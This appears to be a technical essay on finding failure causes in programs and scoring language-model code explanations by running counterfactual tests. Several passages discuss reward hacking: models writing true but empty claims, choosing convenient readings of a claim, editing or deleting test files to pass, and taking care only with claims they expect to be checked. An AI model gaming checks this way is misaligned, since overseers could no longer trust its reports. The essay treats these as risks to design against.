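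An isolated cause may not be a fault. A programmer could prevent the GCC crash by banning "+1.0", avoiding plus nodes or breaking the loop, so "+1.0", the plus nodes and the loop are all equally causes. But C programs are allowed to contain additions, so the first two are not mistakes. Zeller narrowed the search to the moment when the tree changed from correct to faulty, which required a programmer to say which states were correct. The fault was in code that rewrites (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. That code used the same copy of c twice, and the next release fixed this by making a second copy.

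Zeller was surprised by how often he could change variables to "more or less meaningless values" without stopping the program. He explains that the values come from a real run, so they tend to fit together, and that only a few variables affect any one behaviour in a well-organised program. If a mixture of values does cause an unfamiliar error, the test comes out as unresolved and the algorithm tries something else.

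This is only partly reassuring, because an unreachable state can also produce an error that looks like the original. Suppose a C program crashes when it reads item 5 of a ten-item array, because that item is a null pointer. The passing run reads item 2 of a three-item array. If a tool copies only the index 5 into the passing run, the program reads past the end of the array and may crash at the same line with the same backtrace. The tool would count this as the original failure, although the cause is different.

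*Comparative Causality* (Sumner and Zhang, 2013) addresses a related problem, in which the copied part of a state becomes entangled with the part that was already there. Its method runs the program in a way that avoids this, and examines both runs to explain events that happened in only one. Sumner and Zhang also intended their earlier work on memory indexing to make such copying more reliable.

### Finding where the cause changes

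A failure has causes at every moment of a run, so a list of them can be long. In *Locating Causes of Program Failures*, Cleve and Zeller (2005) look for cause transitions, the moments when one variable stops being the cause and another becomes the cause.

Their example is a C program that should sort its arguments but outputs 0 and 11 when given 11 and 14. It passes the wrong size to its sorting function, which therefore sorts three numbers instead of two. The third, `a[2]`, lies just past the end of the array and happens to be 0. The cause of the wrong output is the number of arguments before the call and `a[2]` during the sort. The transition between these causes occurs at the call, which contains the mistake.

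In this example, Cleve and Zeller check the cause in both directions. Setting `a[2]` to 0 in a passing run makes a 0 appear in the output, and setting it to 7 in the failing run changes the output to 7 and 11. But `a[2]` is not faulty, because the program should never have read it.

To find a transition, the algorithm isolates the cause at two moments. If the causes differ, it isolates the cause at a moment in between, and keeps narrowing the interval until it is a single step. For the GCC crash, this took about 12 hours. The last transition was one step away from the faulty code in the 338,000-line compiler.

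Cleve and Zeller tested the method on 129 faulty versions of seven small C programs. For each, they measured how much of the code a programmer could ignore when searching outward from the reported locations:

| Method | Runs where the programmer could ignore at least 90% of the code |
|---|---|
| Comparison with the most similar passing run | 16.5% |
| Cause transitions | 26.4% |
| Cause transitions, skipping code that can't be connected to the failure | 35.7% |

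The paper's claim that cause transitions do "twice as well" as earlier methods depends on the last row. All the figures were also calculated for a programmer who recognises a mistake on sight. In 45% of the runs, the programmer had to examine at least 40% of the code whichever method was used.

*Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) presents DDMIN-LOC, a method that reuses the many passing and failing variants ddmin produces while shrinking a failing input. It compares which statements the program executes on these variants and ranks the statements by suspicion. With the best ranking formula, the median share of code to examine was below 20%. However, the ranking is based on correlation and doesn't test whether a suspicious statement caused the failure. The method also works only for programs that take text as input.

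### Whether these tools help programmers

In *Causal Testing*, Johnson, Brun and Meliou tested Holmes, the tool described earlier, with 37 developers. Each developer worked on six real bugs from a Java library, three with Holmes and three without. They identified the cause 86% of the time with Holmes (96 of 112 attempts) and 80% of the time without it (88 of 110).

That is weak evidence, because if Holmes had no effect, chance alone would give it an advantage at least this large about one time in six (p = 0.17). Developers also took longer on average with Holmes for five of the six bugs. But 20 of the 37 developers rated its most distinctive feature, the similar inputs that pass, as "very useful".

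The researchers also examined 330 bugs by hand to see how widely the method applies, but they could reach a judgment on only 139. They report that the method works for 71% of real bugs and is helpful for 77% of those. They considered it helpful for 76 bugs, which is 55% of those they judged and 23% of all those they examined.

Holmes also relies on the assumption that a small change to the input leaves the correct answer unchanged. For `average`, changing one number should change the result, so a test that still checks for the old answer would be wrong. The assumption matters less when the failure is a crash.

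*Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) applies the same idea to software that controls physical equipment. The inputs to this software are signals that vary over time, so the timing of a change matters as well as its size. The paper's tool, DeCaF, looks for small changes to the signals that would turn a failing test into a passing one. In three case studies, one method succeeded most often, but another had the best balance between success and causal precision. A change can therefore prevent a failure without isolating its cause well.

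### Failures that come and go

When a failure depends on the order in which threads run, a single altered run that passes is weak evidence that the alteration prevented the failure. *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, by Fariha, Nath and Meliou, presents a method called AID for such failures.

AID starts with logs from many successful and failed runs on the same input. It lists every behaviour that occurs in all the failed runs and none of the successful ones, such as "this method returns null" or "these two methods access the same data at once". Many of these are only side effects of the failure's cause. AID orders them by time, since an effect can't come before its cause. It then changes several at once to match the successful runs, for example by making a method return its usual value, delaying a thread, or using a lock to stop two threads from accessing the same data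 simultaneously.

If the failure occurs even once, AID rules out the whole group. If it disappears in every repeat, AID concludes that the group contains a cause and divides it further, although the failure may have disappeared by chance.

The researchers tried AID on six applications with known intermittent failures. "Group testing" in this table means a similar search that ignores the order of events:

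| Application | Suspicious behaviours | Behaviours on the causal path | Rounds with AID | Rounds with group testing, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Npgsql | 14 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Kafka | 72 | 5 | 17 | 33 |
| Azure Cosmos DB | 64 | 7 | 15 | 42 |
| Network control | 24 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Build and test platform | 25 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| Health telemetry | 93 | 10 | 40 | 70 |

In Npgsql, a library for connecting to databases, one thread increased an array index while another was reading it. The second thread then read past the end of the array, which raised an exception that the program didn't handle. AID's explanations matched the developers' own in all six cases. The comparison with group testing somewhat favors AID, because it uses AID's actual number of rounds but the worst case for group testing.

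AID reduces the risk of creating impossible states by restricting what it changes. If a method that looks up an average salary returns null, AID can safely replace the result with 50. It doesn't replace the result of a method that updates a salary, because the method would then report success even though the salary hadn't changed. Developers have to mark which methods are safe.

AID can't handle failures that either of two causes would produce, as in `if a or b`. It looks only for but-for causes, and it assumes each failure has a single root cause.

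Delta debugging also has trouble with intermittent failures, since a failing input that passes once can misdirect the search. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adapts the algorithm to such tests. In a case study with the lift manufacturer Orona, the adapted algorithm shortened test inputs more than the conventional one did. Inputs shortened by either algorithm reproduced the failure more often than the original inputs did.

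### Runs of language-model agents

Researchers have recently applied the same tests to language-model agents, which carry out tasks by choosing one action after another. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests whether a suspected action made a run fail. The system replays the run up to that action, checks that every earlier result matches the original run, then substitutes another action and lets the agent continue on its own.

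An agent may choose differently each time, so the system continues five times with the new action and five times with the original one as a control. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

However, five runs is a small sample. If the agent succeeds half the time whichever action it takes, the new action will still look at least 20 percentage points better in about 38% of such tests, and at least 60 points better in about 5%. A small positive score for one action is therefore weak evidence that it caused the failure.

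*CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a language model suggests replacements for individual steps. For programming and arithmetic tasks, the system checks each suggestion by running the task again. For web browsing, another language model predicts the outcome from the edited record. That prediction may be right, but it doesn't confirm the causal claim because the task isn't run again with the change.

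### Checking "it crashed because x was null"

Null means that a variable refers to no object. In Python the value is `None`, and `users.get(name)` returns it when a dictionary of users has no entry for that name:

```python
def badge(users, name):
    user = users.get(name)
    return user.name + ", " + user.team.name
```

The call `badge(users, "Ann")` stops with the message "'NoneType' object has no attribute 'name'", and someone says that it crashed because `user` was null. The tester can check this as follows:

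1. **Identify the crash.** Record the error, the line and the backtrace. Here the tester also needs the exact expression, because `user.name` and `user.team.name` can fail on the same line with the same message.
2. **Confirm the facts.** Repeat the call, stop just before the last line and check that `user` is `None`. If the crash is intermittent, find out how often it occurs.
3. **Choose a replacement.** "Not null" could mean any object, so take a real one from a call that works, such as `badge(users, "Bob")`. An invented object may cause a new error.
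4. **Change only that variable.** Set `user` to Bob's object before the last line and continue. If the function returns Bob's badge, the claim passes the but-for test. If Bob has no team, the old message appears again, but this time it comes from `user.team.name`.
5. **If the same crash remains, look for another cause.** List what came out differently in the altered run and hold those things at their original values, as with the timer. If the crash then disappears, `user` being null was still a cause, and the report should list what was held fixed. Otherwise, try changing `user` together with another suspect. If the crash disappears only when both change, null was part of the cause.
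6. **Try the reverse.** Set `user` to `None` in the call for Bob. The same crash shows that null is enough to cause it there too. If there is no crash, something else about Ann's call also mattered.
7. **Find out why the variable was null.** Suppose the dictionary lists Ann as "ann". Changing `name` to "ann" before the lookup also prevents the crash, so the capital letter was a cause as well.

In this example, the tester can report that the call crashed because `user` was null, and that `user` was null because the lookup is case-sensitive. To decide what to fix, the programmer still needs to know whether the lookup should ignore case and what the function should do when a user doesn't exist.

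## Scoring code explanations written by language models

A language model's explanation of code may contain several counterfactual claims, some true and some false. The easiest way to score it is to show the code and the explanation to another model and ask for a rating, as in the LongRM rubric. But the rating is only as reliable as the second model's predictions of what the code would do in runs that nobody has made.

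### Judging claims without running the code

To judge "if the weight were over 10, the parcel would go by van" from the code alone, a model has to think of a suitable input and then work out what the program does with it. In April 2026, Hasanov and colleagues tested 13 models on two closely related skills, using their benchmark DexBench, which has 445 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the model sees a program and an input and lists the lines that run. In the other, it changes the input so that the program takes a branch it didn't take before, and the researchers run the program to check.

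On the 47 hardest programs, Claude Sonnet 4 found a suitable input for 43 (91.5%) at the first attempt. It correctly listed the lines of the original run for only 28 (59.6%). It did both for 26 (55.3%), so for 17 programs it could redirect the run without listing exactly which lines had originally run.

The scoring explains part of this gap. A single wrong line number makes a list incorrect, whereas any input that reaches the branch counts as correct. DexBench's score also doesn't depend on how much the new input differs from the original, although a claim about a particular call usually needs a small change. When the models had no original input and could invent their own, GPT-5 Mini's success on the medium-difficulty programs rose from 77% to 93%, so starting from a given run seems to make the task harder. Claude Sonnet 4 misjudged library functions such as `splitlines()`, a mistake that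 one run would expose.

Hidden values cause more trouble, as the 25 to 40% drop in accuracy mentioned earlier suggests. Vashishtha and colleagues also tried two ways of training small models to do better. The first was fine-tuning on worked answers from a stronger model. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives a reward when the final answer is exactly right. All the training programs used short if-else statements. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of exactly correct answers was:

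| Test programs | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else, as in training | 13.9% | 59.0% | 67.8% |
| Longer if-else | 28.2% | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Several hidden values | 17.9% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| `while` loops | 3.3% | 2.1% | 8.1% |

Fine-tuning helped with longer programs but barely helped with several hidden values, and it made the results for `while` loops slightly worse. Reinforcement learning improved all four, and the gains carried over to word problems in ordinary English. Even so, the trained model got more than 90% of the `while` programs wrong.

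Vashishtha and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, grade the reasoning. After reinforcement learning, the models usually followed the right plan, and many of the remaining errors were calculation mistakes, which running the code avoids. The researchers also list trying every possible hidden value as a typical failure. This method works poorly for a model reasoning in prose, but a script can try all seven values of r in the earlier example almost instantly.

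Newer models have replaced all of these. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent ones, again without letting them run code. It used 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs. In each case, the model has to predict the final output for two inputs, one that gives a short run and one that gives a longer run, and the values of certain variables during and after a loop in the longer run. In one case, the loop reads 1,002 characters and the model has to give the values of three variables after 501 passes.

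| Model and setting | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Values during the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-sol, high reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| deepseek-v4-pro-0813, high reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| gpt-5.6-sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

The longer inputs also lead to different branches and larger numbers, so length alone may not explain the drop. The questions about variables use slightly modified code and require a structured answer, which may also make them harder. Library code was much harder still. On 30 inputs to one routine from the network library NetworkX, the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions correctly, and the other six answered none.

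Judging a claim can be easier than predicting an exact output. For example, judging whether a parcel would go by van doesn't require working out the price. But the chance of at least one error grows with the number of claims in an explanation. If a judge is right about 77% of claims and its errors are independent, it will be right about every claim in a six-claim explanation only 21% of the time.

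*InspectCoder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares simulation with execution in a system where a language model uses a debugger to repair code. With a real debugger, the system fixed 67.9% of 607 bugs and took about two minutes per bug. When a second model, Qwen2.5-Max, simulated the debugger's replies, the system fixed 58.9% and took more than nine minutes per bug. A current model would probably simulate the replies better, but a real debugger gives the exact answer.

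If the code needs special hardware or a missing database, a model's prediction may be the only evidence available, and the tester should label it as a prediction. Otherwise, it makes more sense to have a model propose the tests and then run them to get the results. DexBench suggests that models are good at finding inputs, and the tester can check each one by running the program.

### A scoring procedure

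The procedure has five steps:

1. **Extract the claims.** A model copies out every counterfactual sentence in the explanation and splits those that make more than one claim. Other methods have to check factual and general claims.
2. **Write the tests.** A model fills in the fields described earlier, such as the new value and what to hold fixed. The expected result must come from the explanation, even if the code makes it obvious that the explanation is wrong.
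3. **Run the tests.** A program makes a control run and then the altered runs in a sandbox, with a time limit. The sandbox matters because nobody may have read the code or the tests.
4. **Assign verdicts.** An ordinary program compares the results with the expected ones, so no model can talk itself into a pass.
5. **Combine the verdicts** into a score.

For example, suppose a model explains the delivery function's call `quote(8, 10)`, which returned "bike" and 26, and makes six claims:

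| Claim | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the weight were 12, the parcel would go by van | `quote(12, 10)` | van, 39 | Confirmed |
| If the distance were 20, the cost would be 36 | `quote(8, 20)` | bike, 36 | Confirmed |
| If the weight were 10, the parcel would still go by bike | `quote(10, 10)` | bike, 30 | Confirmed |
| If the parcel had gone by van, it would have cost 5 more | Force the branch | van, 31 | Confirmed |
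| If the weight were 11, the cost would be 32 | `quote(11, 10)` | van, 37 | Refuted |
| If a parcel going the same distance cost 40, it would go by van | Search for a weight | None exists | Unresolved |

The fifth claim leaves out the extra charge for a van. The sixth is unresolved because the earlier search found that no permitted weight satisfies its antecedent.

Four of these tests only change an input, so one short script can run them:

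```python
tests = [
    ((12, 10), lambda vehicle, cost: vehicle == "van"),
    ((8, 20), lambda vehicle, cost: cost == 36),
    ((10, 10), lambda vehicle, cost: vehicle == "bike"),
    ((11, 10), lambda vehicle, cost: cost == 32),
]
assert quote(8, 10) == ("bike", 26)
for args, holds in tests:
    print(args, "confirmed" if holds(*quote(*args)) else "refuted")
```

The `assert` line is the control run. The script prints "confirmed" three times and then "refuted". Forcing the branch requires a debugger, and searching for a weight requires a solver.

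Let c, r and u be the numbers of confirmed, refuted and unresolved claims. If the score leaves out unresolved claims, it is

c / (c + r) = 4 / 5 = 0.80.

If it counts them as failures, it is

c / (c + r + u) = 4 / 6 ≈ 0.67.

Leaving unresolved claims out of the score rewards an explanation for being hard to test, but counting them as failures can unfairly penalise it when, for example, the tester's computer runs out of memory.

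A reasonable compromise is to score each unresolved claim according to why it is unresolved. If the test itself failed, the tester should repair and repeat it, and leave the claim out if that doesn't work. If no permitted input satisfies the antecedent, the claim should count as a failure, because it may lead readers to expect a case that can't occur. The explanation of `quote` then scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. The tester should also publish the three counts, since six claims is a small sample and one more error would lower the score to 0.50.

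### True claims that tell the reader nothing

Suppose a rival explanation of the same call makes only two claims:

- If the weight were 9, the function would return a vehicle and a cost.
- If the distance were 11, the weight would still be 8.

Both are true, so this explanation scores 1.0 under either rule, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it. A model trained with this score would probably learn to write such sentences.

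One remedy is to test each confirmed claim on slightly altered versions of the program. A claim that is true of every version says little about this one. Here are four versions of `quote`, each with one change:

| Change to the program | Confirmed claim that is false of the changed version |
|---|---|
| `weight > 12` instead of `weight > 10` | If the weight were 12, the parcel would go by van |
| `weight >= 10` instead of `weight > 10` | If the weight were 10, the parcel would still go by bike |
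| `3 * weight` instead of `2 * weight` | If the distance were 20, the cost would be 36 |
| `cost += 5` deleted | If the parcel had gone by van, it would have cost 5 more |

The first explanation's confirmed claims rule out all four versions and the rival's rule out none, so the tester can report second scores of 4 out of 4 and 0 out of 4. These are better kept separate from the first scores, because an explanation can be informative and still contain errors.

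The tester should choose the versions before reading the explanation and discard any that behave exactly like the original. For example, changing `weight > 10` to `weight >= 11` makes no difference for whole numbers. The tester should also limit the number of claims. Otherwise, an explanation could rule out almost any version by listing hundreds of inputs and outputs, which would be no easier to read than a table of test results.

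This second score also helps to detect omissions. An explanation that never mentions the van can't rule out the version without the extra charge. But small edits to the code may not match what a reader needs to know. A customer may want to know why heavy parcels cost more, while a programmer may worry about negative weights. For an important use, people who know the readers should list in advance the questions that an explanation has to answer, so that they don't simply approve whatever the explanation covers.

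A vague claim, such as "if the parcel were heavy, the price would be noticeably higher", needs specific numbers before it can be tested. If the extraction model chooses them, its choice can determine whether the claim is true. The tester can instead ask the model that wrote the explanation for a precise version. If that model doesn't give one, the claim should count as unresolved because of its wording, and therefore as a failure.

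### Misread claims and convenient readings

A verdict is useful only if the test matches what the sentence means. Suppose an explanation includes "if the weight were 11, the parcel would cost 5 more". The cost would rise from 26 to 37, an increase of 11, so the claim looks false. But the sentence may mean 5 more than the same parcel would cost by bike. The bike price would be 32, so on this reading the claim is true.

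A model that extracts claims can also correct them without anyone noticing. If it has seen the code, it may change "the cost would be 32" to "the cost would be 37", and the explanation then gets credit for a claim it doesn't contain. To prevent this, the extraction model should copy the exact words of each claim without seeing the code. A program can then check that those words occur in the explanation.

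Later mistakes, such as dropping a condition while filling in the fields, need other checks. One is to have a second model turn each finished test back into a sentence without seeing the original, then compare the two sentences. Another is to add sentences with known verdicts to some explanations and count how many the procedure gets right. People should also read a sample of the tests, including some for confirmed claims, because mistakes that raise the score are unlikely to be reported.

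The choice between an input change and a state change gives even more room for error. The last claim about `quote`, on a parcel that cost 40, could get three different verdicts:

| How the tester reads it | Result | Score for the whole explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weight and keep the distance at 10 | Unresolved | 0.80 or 0.67 |
| Overwrite `cost` with 40 just before the function returns | bike, so refuted | 0.67 |
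| Ignore "the same distance" and call `quote(12, 11)` | van, so confirmed | 0.83 |

The third reading is wrong, but a model optimising for a high score might choose it. The risk is greatest during training, when a model that both writes explanations and designs their tests would gain from every favourable reading. A separate model should therefore design the tests, using a rule the developers fixed in advance. If a claim remains ambiguous, the tester can test both readings and count the claim as confirmed only if it holds under both. This may penalise ordinary English, but an author can avoid the penalty by adding a few words, such as "for an empty list".

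The model that wrote the explanation also shouldn't be able to change the tests. Similarly, users of *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) can make test files read-only so that an agent repairing code can't pass by editing or deleting them.

### Cost per claim

Calling `quote` takes almost no time, so most of the time spent scoring a small function goes to the models that extract claims and write tests. Operating a debugger one command at a time is particularly wasteful. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* that each command requires a complete model call and returns only a small piece of the program's state. In their example, an agent sent 29 commands to pdb without making clear progress.

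Their own system returns a record of a whole function call at once, with its arguments, the statements it ran, the changes those statements made and the return value. A tester can save more by having a model write one script that checks all the claims, as in the example above.

InspectCoder gives a rough idea of the cost of a more interactive method. It averaged 33 actions and about 2 cents per bug on its easier set of bugs, and 72 actions and about 4 cents on harder competition problems. Finding and fixing a bug is usually more work than testing one claim, so a test should cost less at the same prices.

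Explanations of programs that vary between runs can take far more computing time to check. An explanation with six claims, each tested with 59 repeats, needs 354 altered runs plus the controls. If each run lasts a minute, the altered runs alone take almost six hours.

When developers score thousands of explanations, they can test a random sample of the claims in each. The model that writes the explanations must not be able to predict which claims they will test, or it could be careful only with those. Sampling makes an individual score less reliable, but the average over many explanations can still be accurate. When someone will act on one particular explanation, it is worth testing every claim.

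### What a true claim doesn't show about the model

A model that has written some code may explain why it wrote it that way. The explanation can describe the program correctly but misstate the model's reasons, and running the program tests only the description of the program.

In *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference. They gave StarCoder, an early code model, an unfinished function to find the largest sum along a path through a triangle of numbers. The code ended with a line that checks whether one number is greater than its neighbour. StarCoder correctly continued by adding the first number if the condition is true and the neighbour if it is false.

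The researchers then reversed the condition, so that it was true when the first number was not greater. The two additions should have changed places, but StarCoder wrote the same lines as before, so the function was wrong.

Suppose StarCoder had explained its first answer by writing, "I add the first number here because the condition has just shown that it is greater". The claim about the program passes a test, because the finished function would add the neighbour if the first number were smaller. But the explanation also implies that StarCoder would have written something else if the condition had shown the opposite, and the second experiment refutes that.

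To test a claim about why a model wrote a piece of code, the tester has to change the model's input rather than the program's. For example, a model may explain that it added the check in `average` because dividing by zero would cause a crash. The tester can ask it to write the function again using a division function that returns 0 when the divisor is 0. If the check still appears just as often, the risk of a crash probably wasn't the reason, and the model may have copied a common pattern. Because models can give different answers to the same request, the tester should make both requests many times.

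Hooda and colleagues systematically tested ten models with such changes. Besides reversing conditions, they swapped independent statements and renamed variables, none of which should stop a model from completing the code correctly. For each task, they recorded whether the change turned a correct completion into an incorrect one, or the reverse. Some changes led to incorrect code in more than 20% of tasks. The models are old, so this figure is weak evidence about current ones, but the method still works and needs no access to a model's internals.

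This kind of test shows what a model's output depends on, but not how the model produces it. Two models might both respond correctly to a reversed condition, one by working through the cases and the other by recognising a familiar function. A programmer who only has to maintain the code can ignore the difference, but it matters more to someone who wants to use the explanation to predict what the model will write next.

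### Agents that use debuggers

Several existing systems already let a language model run a program and look inside it. They differ in whether the model changes anything.

*ChatDBG* (Levin, van Kempen and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that answers questions such as "why is x null?" by operating pdb, GDB or LLDB (another debugger for compiled languages). Its instructions for Python list commands for moving between function calls, printing values and listing code, but none for changing a variable. For safety, ChatDBG also blocks function calls that aren't on an approved list, and it blocks all function calls when debugging compiled programs. It shows proposed fixes to the user without applying them. In tests on students' Python programs, one question led to a usable fix 67% of the time. The model based its diagnoses on the failed run and the code, so its counterfactual claims, including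 "this fix would work", were untested until someone tried them.

debug-gym gives an agent every pdb command, so changing state is possible. In the sessions that Yuan and colleagues print, however, the agents mostly set breakpoints and read values. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaluated `round(10.225, 2)` in the debugger to check how Python rounds. This was a useful experiment, but it left the program as it was. On 300 real software bugs, access to pdb raised the same model's success rate from 37.2% to 48.4%. GPT-4o did slightly worse with pdb than without it.

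InspectCoder does alter state. Its model can stop a program, run any Python code there and let the program continue. In one example, a test failed because a variable called `T1` held a tuple inside another tuple. The model flattened `T1` at a breakpoint and continued, and the program finished without an error. That confirmed the claim "if `T1` were flat at this point, the test would pass" before the model had edited the file. (InspectCoder replaces pdb's own `interact` prompt with one whose changes reach the running program.)

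Changes to program state made up only 11.5% of the model's actions on the easier bugs and 9% on the harder ones. Removing the ability to make them lowered the share of bugs the model fixed from 67.9% to 63.9% on the easier set and from 12.6% to 11.3% on the harder one. Removing the ability to inspect values lowered the shares more, to 61.1% and 9.3%. Wang and colleagues also found that the model changed state more often in successful repairs, but this doesn't show that the changes caused the success, since a model may experiment more once it understands a bug.

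More recent agents may rarely choose a debugger. *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models looked for faults in more than 3,000 programs. When the debugger was optional, the agents used it in only 0.2 to 6.2% of attempts. They usually ran small pieces of code or just read the source. Encouraging them to use the debugger improved accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. A small script is also enough to check a claim about an input, but checking a claim about a variable halfway through a run still requires a debugger or an edited copy of the program.

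debug-gym and InspectCoder both use tests to score the repaired code, and neither scores the explanation. In debug-gym, the reward is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. An agent can therefore succeed with a false explanation or fail with a true one.

### Rewards based on execution

The closest training method to claim-by-claim scoring is ExecVerify, which Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, published in March 2026. It runs a program, records a trace and turns the trace into questions with definite answers. Some ask which statement runs next, and others ask for a variable's value or type. The model also predicts the final output. Its reward is

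R = 2 × ((1 − α) × R_output + α × R_steps),

where R_output is 1 if the predicted output is correct and 0 otherwise, R_steps is the share of questions answered correctly, and α sets the balance between them. Tang and colleagues used α = 0.5 and up to ten questions per program. A model that predicts the output correctly and answers eight of ten questions correctly gets 2 × (0.5 + 0.4), or 1.8 out of a possible 2.

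This training, after a short period of fine-tuning, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven measures of code reasoning from 60.8 to 80.8. With the same preparation but no questions about individual steps, the average was 76.3. Most of that difference came from predicting the next statement, where the model scored 73.0 with the step questions and 51.4 without them. A large gain there is not surprising, because the model had practised that kind of question. But the step questions also led to better results when the researchers later trained the models to write code.

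ExecVerify's questions are about what happened in a recorded run. A separate task, which is closer to a counterfactual test, gives the model an output and has it find an input that produces that output. The model gets the full reward of 2 if running the program on its input produces the right output. This checks a new run, but not a claim about how that run differs from another.

Vashishtha and colleagues rewarded a model for correctly answering a counterfactual question, checking its answer against the results of running the function. But the researchers supplied the question, and only the final answer counted, so the model's reasoning could contain false statements without lowering the reward. The same is true in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, where a model gets +1 for correctly predicting a program's printed output and −1 otherwise.

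*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for code, recommends basing rewards for code generation on execution whenever compilers or tests are available. It also describes Posterior-GRPO, a method that rewards good reasoning only if the resulting code works. This prevents a model from being rewarded for persuasive reasoning that leads to broken code, but the model can still make false claims about what would happen in other cases when its code works.

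No published reward appears to extract the counterfactual claims from a free-form explanation and test them by intervention. ExecVerify turns program runs into questions and rewards, and InspectCoder changes a running program to test an idea, but a reliable way to translate a sentence into the right test is still missing. A reward based on poor translations would teach a model to exploit the translation errors.

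A smaller step would be to ask ExecVerify's questions about altered runs. For the call `average([4, 6, 8])`, for example, the model could be asked which line runs after line 4 if n is set to zero on the first visit. A program can find the answer, line 6, without interpreting any English. This would train the model to answer the counterfactual questions it is given, but the model would still have to learn which ones belong in an explanation.
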